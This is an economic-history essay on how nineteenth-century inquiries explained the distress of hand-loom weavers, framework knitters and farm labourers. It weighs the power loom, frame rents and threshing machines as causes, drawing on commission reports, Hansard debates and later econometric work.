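Allen also calculated the profit on a mill of 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip. With dressing machines and boom prices, the owner would have earned a return of 10 percent at a speed of 36 passes a minute and 15 percent at 38, but would have lost money at 30. Horrocks's loom came into use at 35, so the model fits what happened closely. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, the power loom would have needed a speed of about 64 to be profitable, which Allen thinks it did not reach until 1822. He concludes that the weavers' high earnings made it worth developing the machine that later ruined them, and that without those earnings perhaps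 nobody would have invented it.

He finds support in Ulster, where linen weavers earned about a shilling a day. A cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's manufacturers still used hand looms in the 1840s. Then the Famine reduced the population, wages rose, and power looms spread in the 1850s. The case is imperfect because linen yarn is less elastic than cotton and needed a sturdier machine. But it fits what Symons had seen in Scotland a decade earlier, that employers had no reason to replace weavers whose wages were low enough.

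### The fall that began too early

The power loom cannot have caused the early part of the decline, because hardly any power looms existed when the decline began. Chapman collected the counts below and a series of prices that he thought held roughly for a large part of the trade. The third column assumes that the weaver spent equal amounts on flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

| Period | Price paid for weaving | Food it bought | Power looms in the United Kingdom |
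|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s. 8d. | 281 lb | very few |
| 1804–11 | 20s. | 238 lb | very few |
| 1811–18 | 14s. 7d. | 131 lb | 2,400 (1813) |
| 1818–25 | 8s. 9d. | 108 lb | 14,000 (1820) |
| 1825–32 | 6s. 4d. | 83 lb | 55,500 (1829) |
| 1832–34 | 5s. 6d. | 83 lb | 100,000 (1833) |

The price fell by 21s. 2d. in all. More than half of that had gone by 1811–18, and about 85 percent by 1818–25.

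How much cloth could 14,000 power looms have made in 1820? If each ran at 65 passes a minute for 72 hours a week, it did the work of about one and a half hand looms on Allen's hours. Together they would have matched some 21,000 hand looms, at a time when there were about 240,000. That is less than a tenth, and imports of raw cotton nearly doubled between 1811 and 1821, so there was far more weaving to be done. By 1835 there were 116,801 power looms. Depending on whether they ran at the speed of 1822 or of 1836, they could do the work of between 200,000 and 270,000 hand looms. (The hand weavers were by then working much longer hours than Allen assumes, so the true figure in both years was probably lower.)

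The price of hand weaving also fell for cloths that faced little competition from power looms. Power looms were only beginning to take over the finest work in the 1830s, yet the price for weaving one sort of cambric, a fine cotton, fell from 31s. 6d. in 1800 to 12s. in 1820. In Bolton, where the petitions of 1834 came from, 7,000 to 8,000 people still wove by hand that year and only 733 worked at power looms, which were of little use for the town's goods. The price for weaving one kind of cloth there had still dropped from 29s. in 1797 to 5s. 6d.

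Something else must have started the fall, and the best candidate is how easy weaving was to take up. *The Industrial Revolution* describes how high pay in the boom drew labourers out of farming and forced farmers to raise wages to keep the rest. Coarse weaving took little skill to learn, and Chapman found its weavers in misery at Oldham as early as 1793. Weavers also unintentionally made things worse for one another. When small masters cut the price, weavers worked longer to make up their income, which put still more cloth on the market.

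Overcrowding can explain why weavers stopped earning more than labourers, but it does not easily explain why their wages then fell so far below labourers' wages, because people have little reason to join a trade that pays worse than the work they already have. On Allen's figures, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as hand-loom weavers by the middle of the century. Some of that gap could have opened without the power loom, since Irish migrants may have had worse alternatives than a Lancashire labourer had, and old weavers could not leave. But it is hard to believe that all of it did, when power looms were producing as much cloth as hand looms and getting faster.

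### What the historians disagree about

Allen explains the weavers' boom and collapse as one process, driven by demand and prices. He takes the wartime golden age from Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), and argues that high pay led to the power loom, which lowered the price of cloth and so reduced weavers to bare subsistence. His account is persuasive for the 1820s and after, but less so for cambric weavers, whose rates fell by well over half before a power loom could make their cloth.

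According to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the trade died out because old weavers died and nobody replaced them, or because insecurity and hardship killed them early. *'Alas Poor Weavers'* adds that liberal historians have since disputed both the timing and the cause. Hickson's account of 1840 partly supports Thompson. Hickson found old people stranded at their looms, but he also found young people leaving the trade, so deaths were not the only reason it shrank.

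*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) contrasts two views of machinery. The economist David Ricardo considered mainly its effects on productivity, pay and jobs, while Thompson was also concerned with power, independence and working conditions. This difference changes what counts as the cause of the harm. Cunningham similarly wrote that the real contest was between the cottage and the factory as ways of organising work, and that the weaver clung to his freedom to choose his own hours.

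Hickson's report offers a good test of this because some factories used hand looms. He estimated that a Manchester factory with hand looms would finish a hundred pieces before the same number of home weavers had finished fifty. *The Industrial Revolution* records that a Belfast manufacturer told him it would take 400 country weavers to match the 100 hand looms in his factory. Home weavers stopped for holidays or other jobs, and some sold the yarn. A merchant whose goods had to make a sailing would pay more to a manufacturer who delivered on time. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the hand weavers in these factories had little to complain about.

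This answers one version of the counterfactual test unusually directly. Without the power loom, some cottage weavers would still have lost work to factories. The comparison is not entirely fair, because manufacturers could choose steady workers for their factories, and country weavers with a few acres were not trying to weave all day. It also doesn't rule out the power loom as a cause, because the new machine and the new kind of workplace arrived largely together, and long factory hours were part of what made the early machine profitable.

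### Which findings hold up

Fielden's denial that power looms had caused the distress would have been largely right for the years before about 1815, and the weavers who petitioned against their masters' competition in about 1808 were probably right. But by 1834 Fielden was wrong. Bowring explained the distress at that point better than Fielden did, but not how it had begun.

Taxes and the Corn Laws do not explain why weavers did worse than other people, as Chapman also argued, but the price of food did affect how badly they lived. Between 1804–11 and 1811–18, the price paid for weaving fell by 27 percent, but the amount of food it could buy fell by 45 percent. After 1832, the price fell again while the amount of food it could buy stayed the same. Expensive bread amplified the weavers' hardship, so Hickson's case for repealing the Corn Laws was reasonable as relief, although repeal would not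 have stopped the power loom.

The commission's emphasis on surplus labour was right for the early decline but incomplete for the later one, because by then the power loom was producing much of the surplus by displacing weavers of other cloth. An assistant commissioner who visited a linen district would have found crowded workshops and falling pay, but no power looms nearby. He could have accurately reported that linen weavers were suffering because there were too many of them. To trace the surplus to the power loom, he would have had to ask the newcomers what they used to weave.

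The most serious mistake was Hickson's claim that the power loom had made its own market. The claim was partly true of the 1820s, when the number of cotton hand looms was steady or rising while power looms multiplied. But Hickson judged how the weavers were doing by the number of looms, which was slow to change. In Allen's account, pay collapsed in the 1820s and employment fell later. By the 1840s, he argues, the power loom had driven Britain's cotton hand-loom weavers out of business, though Chapman found some hand weaving well into the second half of the century.

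The timing of the inquiry made this mistake easy. In 1838 a visitor would have seen people out of work because of events in America, hand looms still busy in most weaving towns, and some fabrics that cost slightly more to make by power than by hand. These observations were accurate that year, but four years later the best power looms ran about 30 percent faster. Leonard Horner, a factory inspector, reported in November 1845 that the number of power looms in his district had more than doubled in ten years, to 142,950.

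The commissioners could not have known that. They did write that machines such as the power loom "are of slow introduction", and Chapman thought they had good reasons, since Edmund Cartwright had invented the first power loom half a century earlier. But the number of power looms in the United Kingdom had more than doubled in six years, from 55,500 in 1829 to 116,801 in 1835. The commission's own papers included those counts, in the same volume as Hickson's report.

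## The framework knitters' inquiry of 1845

By the 1840s the framework knitters were about as poor as the weavers, but no steam-driven machine had taken their work. Victoria County History's *The City of Leicester* (1958) records that a Loughborough firm tried to drive a stocking frame by steam in 1829 and gave up. Another Loughborough firm introduced steam-driven frames only after 1844. Cunningham wrote in *The Industrial Revolution* that there could be "no pretence" that mechanical improvements had degraded these workers, and he blamed "reckless competition".

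The number of hand frames rose 64 percent, from 29,595 in 1812 to 48,482 in 1844, according to Knitting Together. A frame earned its owner a weekly rent, so people bought frames that the trade did not need. According to Higgens, 792 of Derbyshire's 6,797 frames were out of work in 1844. William Biggs, a Leicester manufacturer quoted in the Victoria County History, said that a third of Leicestershire's had been idle in 1840. Taking the growth in frames as a good sign for the knitters would repeat the mistake Hickson made when he took the survival of hand looms as a good sign for the weavers.

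### The petition and the nine conclusions

A parliamentary select committee had already considered frame rent in 1812. Its members doubted the value of regulating frame rents but wanted more openness about them, according to a summary of their report on the history site Luddite Bicentenary (2012). Only one hosier (a merchant who supplied yarn and sold the finished stockings) had been willing to give evidence.

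In 1843 more than 25,000 knitters signed a petition. According to the Victoria County History, they wanted a commission that would settle disputes with employers, fix rates of pay and make general rules for the trade. Knitting Together lists their complaints as wages, unemployment, new machinery, frame rents and imported hosiery. Instead of the commission, they got an inquiry into the trade by Richard Muggeridge. He heard knitters, hosiers, doctors, clergymen and the mayor of Leicester, and in 1845 he ended his report with nine conclusions about why the trade was in such a bad state.

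Muggeridge's first conclusion was that truck, the payment of wages in goods, was still common, although Parliament had banned it in 1831. One estimate, which nobody could check, was that it affected a fifth of the knitters in Leicester and four-fifths of those in the county. The Victoria County History says employers got round the ban through shops owned by their wives or sons, who were there when the knitters were paid on Saturday night to collect what they owed. Muggeridge's second conclusion was that earnings were low, which describes the harm more than its cause.

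MPs later read out several other conclusions in the Commons. Hansard's *Hosiery Manufacture Bill* (1847) records Muggeridge's view that the "leading cause" of low wages was the gap between the number of knitters and the work available. He found that the number kept growing and never adjusted to demand, "primarily" because unemployed people from any trade could enter framework knitting and quickly learn its common branches. Hansard's *Payment of Wages Bill* (1853) records a further conclusion that frame rents and other deductions "very powerfully influenced and encouraged" this surplus of knitters, because they made it profitable to spread work among more people than it needed. Outside investors had made this easier by bringing too many frames into the trade.

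Muggeridge gave a much better kind of answer than the weavers' committee had ten years earlier, because he ranked his causes and connected them. In his account, easy entry and frame rents produced a surplus of knitters, which in turn lowered pay. Cunningham wrote in *The Industrial Revolution* that Muggeridge regarded the spreading of work as the main cause of the distress, but that overstates what Muggeridge wrote, since he put easy entry first.

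### How frame rent worked

Hosiers gave work first to the frames that earned them rent, which helps explain why so many knitters rented. This was a bigger obstacle to owning a frame than the price. A new frame still cost £20 or more, but in slack times a used one might sell for a few shillings. Charles Packe, a Leicestershire MP, offered to help some knitters buy their own frames. According to Hansard, they told him this would ruin them, because a man who owned his frame could get no employment. The Victoria County History adds that some owners paid a hosier half-rent on their own frames to get work.

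Hosiers owned many of the frames. Butchers, bakers, publicans and servants owned others as investments, and people in the trade called these "independent" frames. Sir John Hobhouse, who represented Nottingham, told the House in 1847 that 10,000 of the 40,000 frames in the midland counties were independent, according to Hansard.

Most knitters did not deal directly with either kind of owner. A middleman hired frames, let them to knitters, fetched the yarn from the hosier's warehouse and took back the finished stockings. He deducted the frame rent from each knitter's pay, along with charges for winding the yarn, carrying the work and, if the frame stood in his shop, the space it took up.

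The knitter rented his frame by the week, so he still owed rent when there was little yarn to knit. Most Leicester manufacturers denied charging full rent when work was scarce, but the Victoria County History calls the case against the middlemen "quite clear". John Curtis, a Leicester knitter, told Muggeridge, "I have paid for setting his machinery going." He said he had spent whole weeks getting a broken frame to work, and the master had still deducted full charges on Saturday night.

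Biggs, by then an MP, defended the rent in the Commons in 1853, saying that without it a manufacturer could not tell whether a knitter miles away was using the frame to work for a rival. Some manufacturers also argued that rent protected employment, because an employer who wanted his rent had to give out work. Muggeridge thought this unsound. It was partly true, since rent gave the employer a reason to give every frame some work, but it gave him no reason to give any frame a full week's work.

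The rate of profit on frame rents depends on how one values the frames. The largest owners told Muggeridge that they earned about 7½ percent a year, which he thought much too low. Biggs's evidence, quoted in Hansard, was that 1,000 frames worth £8,000 brought in £5,100 over the two good years of 1835 and 1836 and cost £2,450 to repair. That is a return of nearly 17 percent a year after repairs, although many frames stood idle from 1837 to 1843. William Felkin, who collected statistics on the trade, described a middleman who bought sixty glove frames for about £500 and cleared £500 from them in a year. Such returns explain why people outside the trade, such as butchers, might buy stocking frames.

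### Spreading the work

Suppose, with invented figures, that a middleman has enough yarn to keep 10 frames busy for a week. A knitter with a full week's work would earn 12s. at the usual piece rate, and the frame rent is 2s. The middleman could instead share the same yarn among 15 frames.

| Invented week | 10 frames | 15 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Piece-rate pay for all the stockings | 120s. | 120s. |
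| Frame rent collected | 20s. | 30s. |
| Left for all the knitters | 100s. | 90s. |
| Left for each knitter | 10s. | 6s. |

The output is the same, but the middleman collects another 10s. If he has to hire the five extra frames at 1s. each, he still gains 5s. Each of the original ten knitters loses 4s., of which 1s. goes to the middleman and 3s. to the five extra knitters. Someone who looked only at the 2s. rent would miss most of the damage, which comes from sharing ten people's work among fifteen.

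Hansard's *Payment of Wages Hosiery Bill* records a real arrangement of this kind, described in a knitter's letter that Sir Henry Halford, a Leicestershire MP, read to the House in 1854. The middleman rented twelve frames from a manufacturer, who gave him full work for them. He then hired nine or ten independent frames at 9d. or 1s. a week and divided the same work among them all. He charged each knitter between 3s. 6d. and 5s. a week. Nine extra frames would have brought in at least 31s. 6d. a week and cost no more than 9s. to hire, though he also had to house and light them. The knitter added that middlemen preferred slow and idle hands because steady workers complained more.

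Muggeridge saw that spreading the work kept surplus workers in the trade. In a passage reprinted in *The Industrial Revolution*, he wrote that a workman might spend months "on the borders of starvation", with just enough work to stop him looking for another trade. Spreading the work also kept extra stockings coming onto the market during a slump, and manufacturers short of money sold them for whatever they could get, which pushed prices down further. Some masters did it because they thought a little pay for everyone was kinder than none for some.

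In 1853 Halford put a good question to those who explained everything by supply and demand. If knitters' pay had fallen because there were too many knitters, why had frame rents risen when there were also too many frames? According to Hansard, Biggs replied that badly paid knitters used their frames harder, which tripled the cost of repairs. This may explain some of the increase, but not why knitters paid full rent on idle frames. Knitters could not rent from the cheapest owner, because middlemen gave work only to those who rented frames from them.

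### What the Leicester knitters earned

Thirty Leicester witnesses told Muggeridge what they paid in frame rent, and the average was 1s. 10d. a week. Forty-five gave their total charges, which averaged 3s. 10d. and ranged from 2s. to 5s. 3d. The Victoria County History, which worked out both averages, does not list rent among the charges. But the letter of 1854 gives a similar sum for everything the middleman took, so the 3s. 10d. probably includes rent.

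In 1847 the Leicester Board of Guardians, which ran the town's poor relief, published the earnings of 500 knitters for one week. They had earned £194, from which their employers deducted £77, or almost 40 percent. On average a knitter earned 7s. 9d. and took home 4s. 8d. It was a bad year, in which more than 17,000 people in the Leicester poor-law district received relief.

The rent system made any slump worse for knitters, whatever had caused it, because their charges stayed the same when their work fell. A knitter who earned 12s. in a week and paid 3s. 10d. in charges kept 8s. 2d. If his work halved, he kept 2s. 2d., a fall of 73 percent.

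Masters and workers gave Muggeridge very different accounts of pay. The Victoria County History arranged their evidence by the percentage of the workforce said to earn each weekly wage.

| Weekly wage | Workers' evidence, before deductions | Workers' evidence, after deductions | Masters' evidence, after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10s. | 42.3 | 73 | 45.3 |
| 10s.–15s. | 25 | 23 | 21.6 |
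| 15s.–20s. | 25 | 4 | 19.5 |
| 20s.–25s. | 3.8 | none | 10.6 |
| 25s.–30s. | 3.8 | none | 2.7 |

The masters' figures for take-home pay closely resemble the workers' figures before deductions, with 67 percent below 15s. in each. Only 52 workers gave evidence on wages, and they may have been unusually poor. But only one of the masters supplied lists for their lower-paid workers. Joseph Biggs, another large manufacturer, said wages ran from 9s. to 25s. for a 48-hour week, but admitted that most people worked much less than 48 hours. The workers' figures were probably closer to the truth, as the Victoria County History also concludes.

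It is harder to settle whether wages had halved since 1815. William Biggs estimated in 1841 that they had fallen by more than half after deductions. The piece rate for a dozen of one kind of stocking had dropped from 7s. 6d. to 4s. 6d., and for another from 15s. to 7s. 3d. Muggeridge put the average fall across the trade at 30 to 40 percent over thirty years. The Victoria County History doubts these figures and suggests that wages had stood still while the knitters' standard of living fell. It cites Cobbett, who in 1821 refused to believe that wages could be so low, because the knitters should "all have been dead long ago".

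The difference between a piece rate and a weekly income is a better reason for doubt than Cobbett's disbelief, which is poor evidence. If the rate fell by 40 percent, a knitter who made two-thirds more stockings would earn as much as before, and some may have managed this by working longer hours or using better frames. But if weekly wages held steady, something else must have made the knitters poorer. Heavier charges and more idle weeks are likely causes, so the historian's doubt may strengthen the case against frame rent.

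### Was frame rent really to blame?

Frame rent was too old to explain the decline by itself. Knitters had complained of it to Parliament in 1779, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, yet Higgens describes the early 1780s as the trade's best period. A manufacturer told the Commons in 1855 that the charges were as old as the industry and so had no influence on the present distress.

But the system had changed: middlemen appeared between about 1812 and 1816 and had become numerous by 1820. Frame rent, commonly 9d. a week around 1780, had roughly doubled by the time of Muggeridge's inquiry, though part of the increase was for wider frames. The rent could cause new harm once middlemen could hire extra frames and spread the work across them.

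Knitters were also using a new hand-worked machine, the wide frame, which made several stockings at a time, while the old narrow frame made only one. According to Hansard, William Biggs said in 1853 that a strong boy or girl at a wide frame could do the work of six men at narrow ones. He called the growth of wide frames the principal cause of the distress and compared it to the arrival of the power loom. Biggs was a manufacturer who charged frame rent, so he had an obvious reason to blame something other than the rents. But the petitioners of 1843 had also complained of new machinery, and many knitters blamed "cut-ups", cheap stockings knitted straight instead of shaped on the frame.

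In 1844 Derbyshire had 466 wide frames and 5,697 narrow ones. If Biggs's ratio held there, the wide frames could have made about half as much as all the narrow ones together, so Cunningham's claim that mechanical improvement did no harm is too strong. Muggeridge found that the piece rate had fallen by 40 percent for a plain stocking that nobody made on improved machines, but cheaper stockings could still have taken customers away from it.

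Manufacturers also blamed competition from Saxony. William Biggs said that Leicester exported about 10 percent of its hosiery in 1845, compared with 30 percent some twenty years earlier. The Victoria County History finds that, apart from silk, British hosiery exports neither really declined nor grew between 1814 and 1843. Hansard records that an opponent of Halford's 1847 bill read out a letter from Chemnitz, in Saxony. According to the letter, frames there rented for only 3d. to 7d. a week, yet stocking makers earned just 2s. 6d. to 3s. 6d. If the letter was accurate, low frame rents did not guarantee good pay.

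### Why Muggeridge did not aim at the rent

Muggeridge recommended that the trade either have fewer workers or expand enough to employ the ones it had, and that it make better stockings to more attractive designs. The advice on design was sensible, because knitters of fancy goods earned more. But he gave no good way of reducing the number of workers. He himself had explained that a knitter with hungry children would take any job he could get for them, so "chance, rather than choice" usually decided their trade. Meanwhile, according to Hansard, the MP Thomas Duncombe said that frame owners were going into farming districts to recruit more children.

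Muggeridge did not recommend a ban on frame rent, perhaps partly because he thought the law already prohibited it. On his advice, the knitters brought a test case under the Truck Act of 1831, which required employers to pay wages in money. The Court of Queen's Bench ruled against them. A minister later explained that, in the court's view, the frame had earned part of the wages and the knitter only the rest, so the master could deduct the frame's share.

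Muggeridge may also have doubted that any new law would help. The minister Thomas Milner Gibson told the Commons in 1847 that Muggeridge thought it futile to expect legislation to improve the knitters' condition. In the same debate, Sir John Easthope, a Member for Leicester, held up the report and insisted that Muggeridge had called for new regulations. The report ran to more than a thousand pages, and each side could find support in it. Opponents of a ban quoted its conclusion about surplus labour, while Halford quoted the one about frame rents.

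The opponents' main economic argument was that a ban would leave the knitter no better off, because masters who could not deduct 2s. from 12s. would offer 10s. instead. In the invented example, this is true of the ten fully employed knitters. But a ban would also remove the middleman's gain from spreading the work. If he paid 10s. for each frame's worth of stockings and collected no rent, he would pay 100s. in wages whether he used 10 frames or 15. The five extra frames would only add to his expenses, so he would stop using them.

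The five extra knitters would then lose 6s. a week each and have to find other work. This is a serious objection, which the benevolent masters understood. But Muggeridge had already recommended that the trade employ fewer people. Banning frame rent was one of the few practical ways to do that, and it would have raised the pay of those who stayed.

### From the test case to the Act of 1874

Halford spent years trying to change the law. His bill of 1847 would have abolished frame rents and middlemen, and the Commons rejected it by 77 votes to 58. His bill of 1853, which dealt with deductions from wages more generally, lost by 186 to 125. Some manufacturers supported him because they could not give up frame rent while their rivals kept it. William Biggs spoke against the 1853 bill, but his brother John wrote the next year that manufacturers would never voluntarily pay wages without deductions,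 and that he would welcome a law. One Leicester firm, Preston and Company, had paid wages in full for eight years and reported no more disputes about rent at the pay table.

In 1854 Halford introduced a simpler bill for hosiery alone. It passed its second reading by 120 votes to 73 and went to the Select Committee on Payment of Wages Bill, which was also considering truck in other trades. The Victoria County History says that a committee set up in 1854 clearly condemned frame rents. Hansard records Halford telling the House on 8 March 1855 that the committee had not even approached the hosiery trade, so the condemnation cannot date from the 1854 session. The House then refused him leave to reintroduce the bill, by 96 votes to 58. Hansard also records that Packe moved on 20 March to reappoint the committee for hosiery only, so the condemnation presumably came later, but no Act followed.

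A royal commission on truck found the old practices still going on in 1871. Samuel Odams, a leading Leicester hosier, told it that he had made up to £1,200 a year from frame rents and charged them even when his knitters were ill. According to Hansard, Albert Pell and three other Members introduced a new bill on 21 May 1874, and it became law that year as the Hosiery Manufacture (Wages) Act. (The Victoria County History dates the abolition of frame rents to 1875, apparently by mistake.) The Act required employers to pay workers their wages without any deduction.

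By then it was too late to learn what a ban would have done for the knitters of 1845. William Cotton had brought out a successful power-driven machine in 1864, and compulsory schooling was taking away the children who wound yarn for the hand frames. The Victoria County History considers the end of frame rent perhaps the most important reason the move to factories sped up in the 1870s, but all these changes came close together. By 1890 power machines made about 95 percent of the industry's output. Factory workers earned more, but many older hand knitters lost their work.

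Opponents had always said that a master would get round a ban on frame rents by paying wages in full and collecting the rent in the next room. In December 1890 the county court at Leicester heard a similar case, in which workers had been handing back 10 percent of their wages to their employer. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary told the Commons that the court had ruled these payments were not frame rents, and he declined to change the Act.

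But unlike a weekly rent, a 10 percent charge on 120s. worth of stockings brings in 12s. whether ten people make them or fifteen, so the employer gains nothing by spreading the work. Someone had proposed almost the same arrangement to three manufacturers at Sutton-in-Ashfield in 1847, at a penny in the shilling in place of rent. According to Hansard, one saw no serious objection, but the other two were strongly opposed.

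## Threshing machines, the riots of 1830 and the Poor Law Commission

Farm labourers had a more direct complaint against a machine than the weavers or knitters did, because the threshing machine took over work that had supplied up to half their winter income. A machine driven by horses or water could finish in weeks what had kept labourers busy for months, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019).

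The first riots broke out in August 1830 in the village of Elham, Kent. By the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on local officials. People called them the Captain Swing riots, after the invented name that rioters signed on threatening letters. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, according to Caprettini and Voth, so about five incidents in six were of some other kind. The army put down the riots and judges passed 252 death sentences, but the government carried out only a few.

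Parliament knew about the machines. In February 1832, the month the government announced the Poor Law Commission, Hansard records a petition from William Cross, a farmer near Dover. Rioters had destroyed his threshing machine the previous November, and he could not get compensation because the law on riot damage did not list threshing machines.

### What one man reported from East Sussex

The commission's job was to examine poor relief, not to explain the riots. Its best-known account of them comes from Ashurst Majendie, the assistant commissioner for Kent, Sussex and Essex. It appeared in 1833 in the Poor Law Commissioners' *Extracts from the Information Received by His Majesty's Commissioners*. Several people in that volume gave conflicting explanations of the Sussex riots.

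| Who | Explanation of the Sussex riots |
|---|---|
| Majendie, in his covering letter | low pay for single men, harsh treatment of the unemployed, and payment in shop tickets |
| Majendie, in his account of the district | smuggling, "a main cause"; he also complained of beer-shops and weak policing |
| A farmer at Northiam | the mixing of wages with poor relief, as the "remote cause" |
| A labourer at Brede | an assistant overseer's abusive manner |
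| The compiler of the index | allowances, as "the ultimate cause" |

An allowance was money a parish paid to top up a labourer's wages, usually according to the size of his family. At Lenham in Kent, the parish made up a married man's income to 10s. a week if he was out of work or only partly employed, and to 20s. if he had eight children.

Readers can easily mistake Majendie's opinions for those of the whole commission. The Peel Web's *Report of the Poor Law Commissioners on the agricultural disturbances of 1830* reprints part of his account as the official reasons for the violence. But in the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, Senior and his colleagues explained that each assistant had chosen his own extracts, and that the commissioners had seen very few of the full reports by then. They also admitted that critics were partly right to complain about opinions in the index. Other people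 had compiled it, and the commissioners had not looked at it until the volume had been circulating for some time.

Majendie's evidence on beer-shops is weak. He described them as hidden places where poachers and smugglers planned their crimes. According to Hungerford Virtual Museum's *Berkshire to Botany Bay*, these shops first opened in October 1830, when a new Act allowed people to sell beer from private houses, so they cannot have started riots that began in August. Labourers may have used them to plan the Sussex riots of early November, but by then the shops had been open for less than four weeks.

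His claim about the police was better supported. Village constables were usually artisans who served for a year, and they could do nothing against a mob of several hundred. This helps to explain why the riots spread, but not why they started.

Majendie's evidence on smuggling is more interesting than his conclusion. Labourers around Bexhill had worked on farms in summer and for smugglers in winter. A man who carried tubs ashore earned at least 5s. a night, while a day's farm work paid 2s. to 2s. 3d. Then the coastguard suppressed much of the trade, and the poor-rate (the local tax that paid for relief) went up. A local overseer told him that "the putting down smuggling is the ruin of the coast".

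So the coastguard had taken away winter income, just as a threshing machine did. Majendie recorded this, but he blamed smuggling itself, saying it had taught labourers to act in gangs at night, resist authority and expect a high standard of living. Both accounts could be true, but they lead to opposite results in the counterfactual test. Reducing smuggling should have reduced the trouble if smuggling caused the riots by teaching bad habits, but increased it if smuggling had been keeping labourers out of poverty.

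Allowances raise a similar problem. At Brede, where the Sussex riots began, parish officers had tried to stop regular allowances for children in the summer of 1829. Majendie named cuts to allowances as one cause of discontent around Lenham. Northiam had abolished its regular scale for four or five years until rioters forced the parish to restore it. Rioters in East Sussex generally demanded 1s. 6d. a week for every child after the second. This is good evidence that labourers rioted partly because parishes had cut allowances, which is very different from allowances causing the riots. The Northiam farmer argued, more subtly, that decades of allowances had made labourers independent of their employers and left farmers too poor to pay good workers properly. Testing this would require looking at parishes that had never paid allowances.

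The Brede labourer's story shows how a grievance over relief could turn into one over wages. Three men mending a road were complaining about Abel, the assistant overseer, and decided to get rid of him. The farmers agreed in writing to his removal and to wages of 2s. 3d. a day, rising to 2s. 6d. in spring. On 5 November about 300 men then put Abel in a small cart he had ordered made for hauling stone and took him out of the parish. The labourer was sure the men would never have met to demand higher wages if they had not met to remove Abel.

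Majendie doesn't list the removal of threshing machines among the rioters' usual demands. He may have been right to leave it out. Bagshaw explains in *The 1832 Poor Law Commission's Answers to Rural Queries* that the riots changed as they spread from east Kent into the Weald, the wooded country that runs into Sussex. Arson became more common than machine-breaking, and labourers complained more about taxes and tithes (the tenth of farm produce owed to the clergy). An accurate report on East Sussex could therefore be a poor guide to the riots elsewhere.

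In March 1833 the Poor Law Commissioners wrote that bad administration of relief had spread to almost every part of the country, including manufacturing towns, and was getting worse. They named intimidation of people who opposed generous relief as one of the most widespread causes of this. They were therefore treating the riots as a cause of bad relief, whatever had caused the riots themselves. Their 1834 report recommended that able-bodied people receive relief only in workhouses, under the control of a central authority.

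### Question 53

The commissioners also sent a questionnaire to rural parishes. The last of its 53 questions asked for any information about "the causes and consequences of the agricultural Riots and Burning" of 1830 and 1831. This was fair because it didn't suggest an answer. Question 36 was more leading, because it asked whether the money invested in local farming was increasing or diminishing, and then whether the respondent attributed the change to the administration of the poor laws.

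At Goudhurst in Kent, the churchwarden and the overseer could think of no cause for the riots except the "pernicious publications" that labourers were reading. A third respondent, Giles Miller, was bewildered that anyone there had protested, although almost a third of the inhabitants were receiving relief outside the workhouse. None of the three gave the poor laws as a major cause of unrest, and Bagshaw found the same in many other Kent returns. Hungerford Virtual Museum quotes two parish officers at Thatcham in Berkshire who blamed violent publications that labourers read in beer-shops, which combined two popular explanations. In Wiltshire, people also blamed the revolution in France, the radical speaker Henry Hunt, the poor law and the lack of land for labourers to cultivate.

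About 90 percent of parishes did not reply. The more than 1,200 that did held about a fifth of the population. The respondents were mostly clergymen, farmers, overseers and other people of some standing. According to Bagshaw, only one parish's answers came from a labourer, John Denson, a "labouring gardener" at Waterbeach in Cambridgeshire.

The commissioners knew that witnesses could be ignorant or prejudiced, but argued that with enough witnesses these errors would tend to "compensate one another". This works if the errors are independent. If one overseer overestimates the number of idle men and the next underestimates it, their average may be about right. But overseers and farmers shared an interest in keeping the poor-rate down, as well as many opinions about labourers. Asking another thousand of them would make those opinions look better established without making them more accurate.

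The report's timing is also worrying. Senior and his colleagues wrote that they had prepared its outline at the beginning of the parliamentary session of 1833, and that they then had only to add references to the evidence and any additions or exceptions it might require. They had many answers to the questionnaire by then, but few of the assistants' reports had arrived before January. The Peel Web's *The 1832 Commission of Enquiry into the operation of the Poor Laws* adds that the investigators had started from a hypothesis about allowances and indiscriminate relief. It was reasonable to start from a hypothesis, but the commissioners should have looked for evidence that could disprove it. To their credit, they printed every answer they received, although they thought perhaps half were worthless.

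### Finding the machines

Nobody in 1830 kept a national list of threshing machines. The economists Caprettini and Voth compiled one by searching 118,758 issues of sixty regional newspapers, published between January 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 useful advertisements from 466 parishes. Most were for sales that included a threshing machine, such as the sale of a farm at Ashprington in Devon in 1829. One manufacturer, William Forge, had published the names and locations of his customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines from the *General Views of Agriculture*, a set of county surveys by writers who had toured farms and noted where they saw one. They took details of the riots from a database that other researchers had built from court records and newspapers.

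The data cover 9,674 parishes, of which about 5 percent had a recorded threshing machine and 14 percent had at least one riot. Riots were nearly twice as likely in parishes with a recorded machine as in the rest.

They then used ordinary regression to estimate how many more riots were associated with each extra machine among otherwise similar parishes. They allowed for population density, the share of people working in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distances to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each extra machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, or 0.35 after also allowing for regional differences. The average parish had 0.31 riots, so either increase would slightly more than double that number.

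Some link between threshing machines and riots was inevitable, because labourers could break machines only in parishes that had them. But according to Caprettini and Voth's appendix, about three-quarters of the extra riots in those parishes took other forms, such as arson and threatening letters. The machines seem to have made labourers angry enough to attack other things as well.

### Why the second estimate is so much larger

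Ordinary regression cannot show whether the machines caused the riots, so Caprettini and Voth used an instrument, a variable that influenced where farmers used machines but had no effect of its own on riots. Their instrument was the share of heavy clay soil in each parish.

Early machines could thresh wheat at a profit, but not oats or barley. British clay was mostly hard to work and held water, so farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soil. A parish with only heavy soil had, on average, 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a similar parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, we can divide one number by the other:

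0.218 fewer riots ÷ 0.034 fewer machines = about 6.4 riots per machine

The estimate that allows for regional differences is about 6.6. These estimates are more than 16 times as large as those from ordinary regression.

Caprettini and Voth give three possible reasons for the gap. Farmers may have avoided machines where riots were likely. Parishes with machines may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The list of machines is also very incomplete, which makes the comparison between parishes with and without them less accurate. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one.

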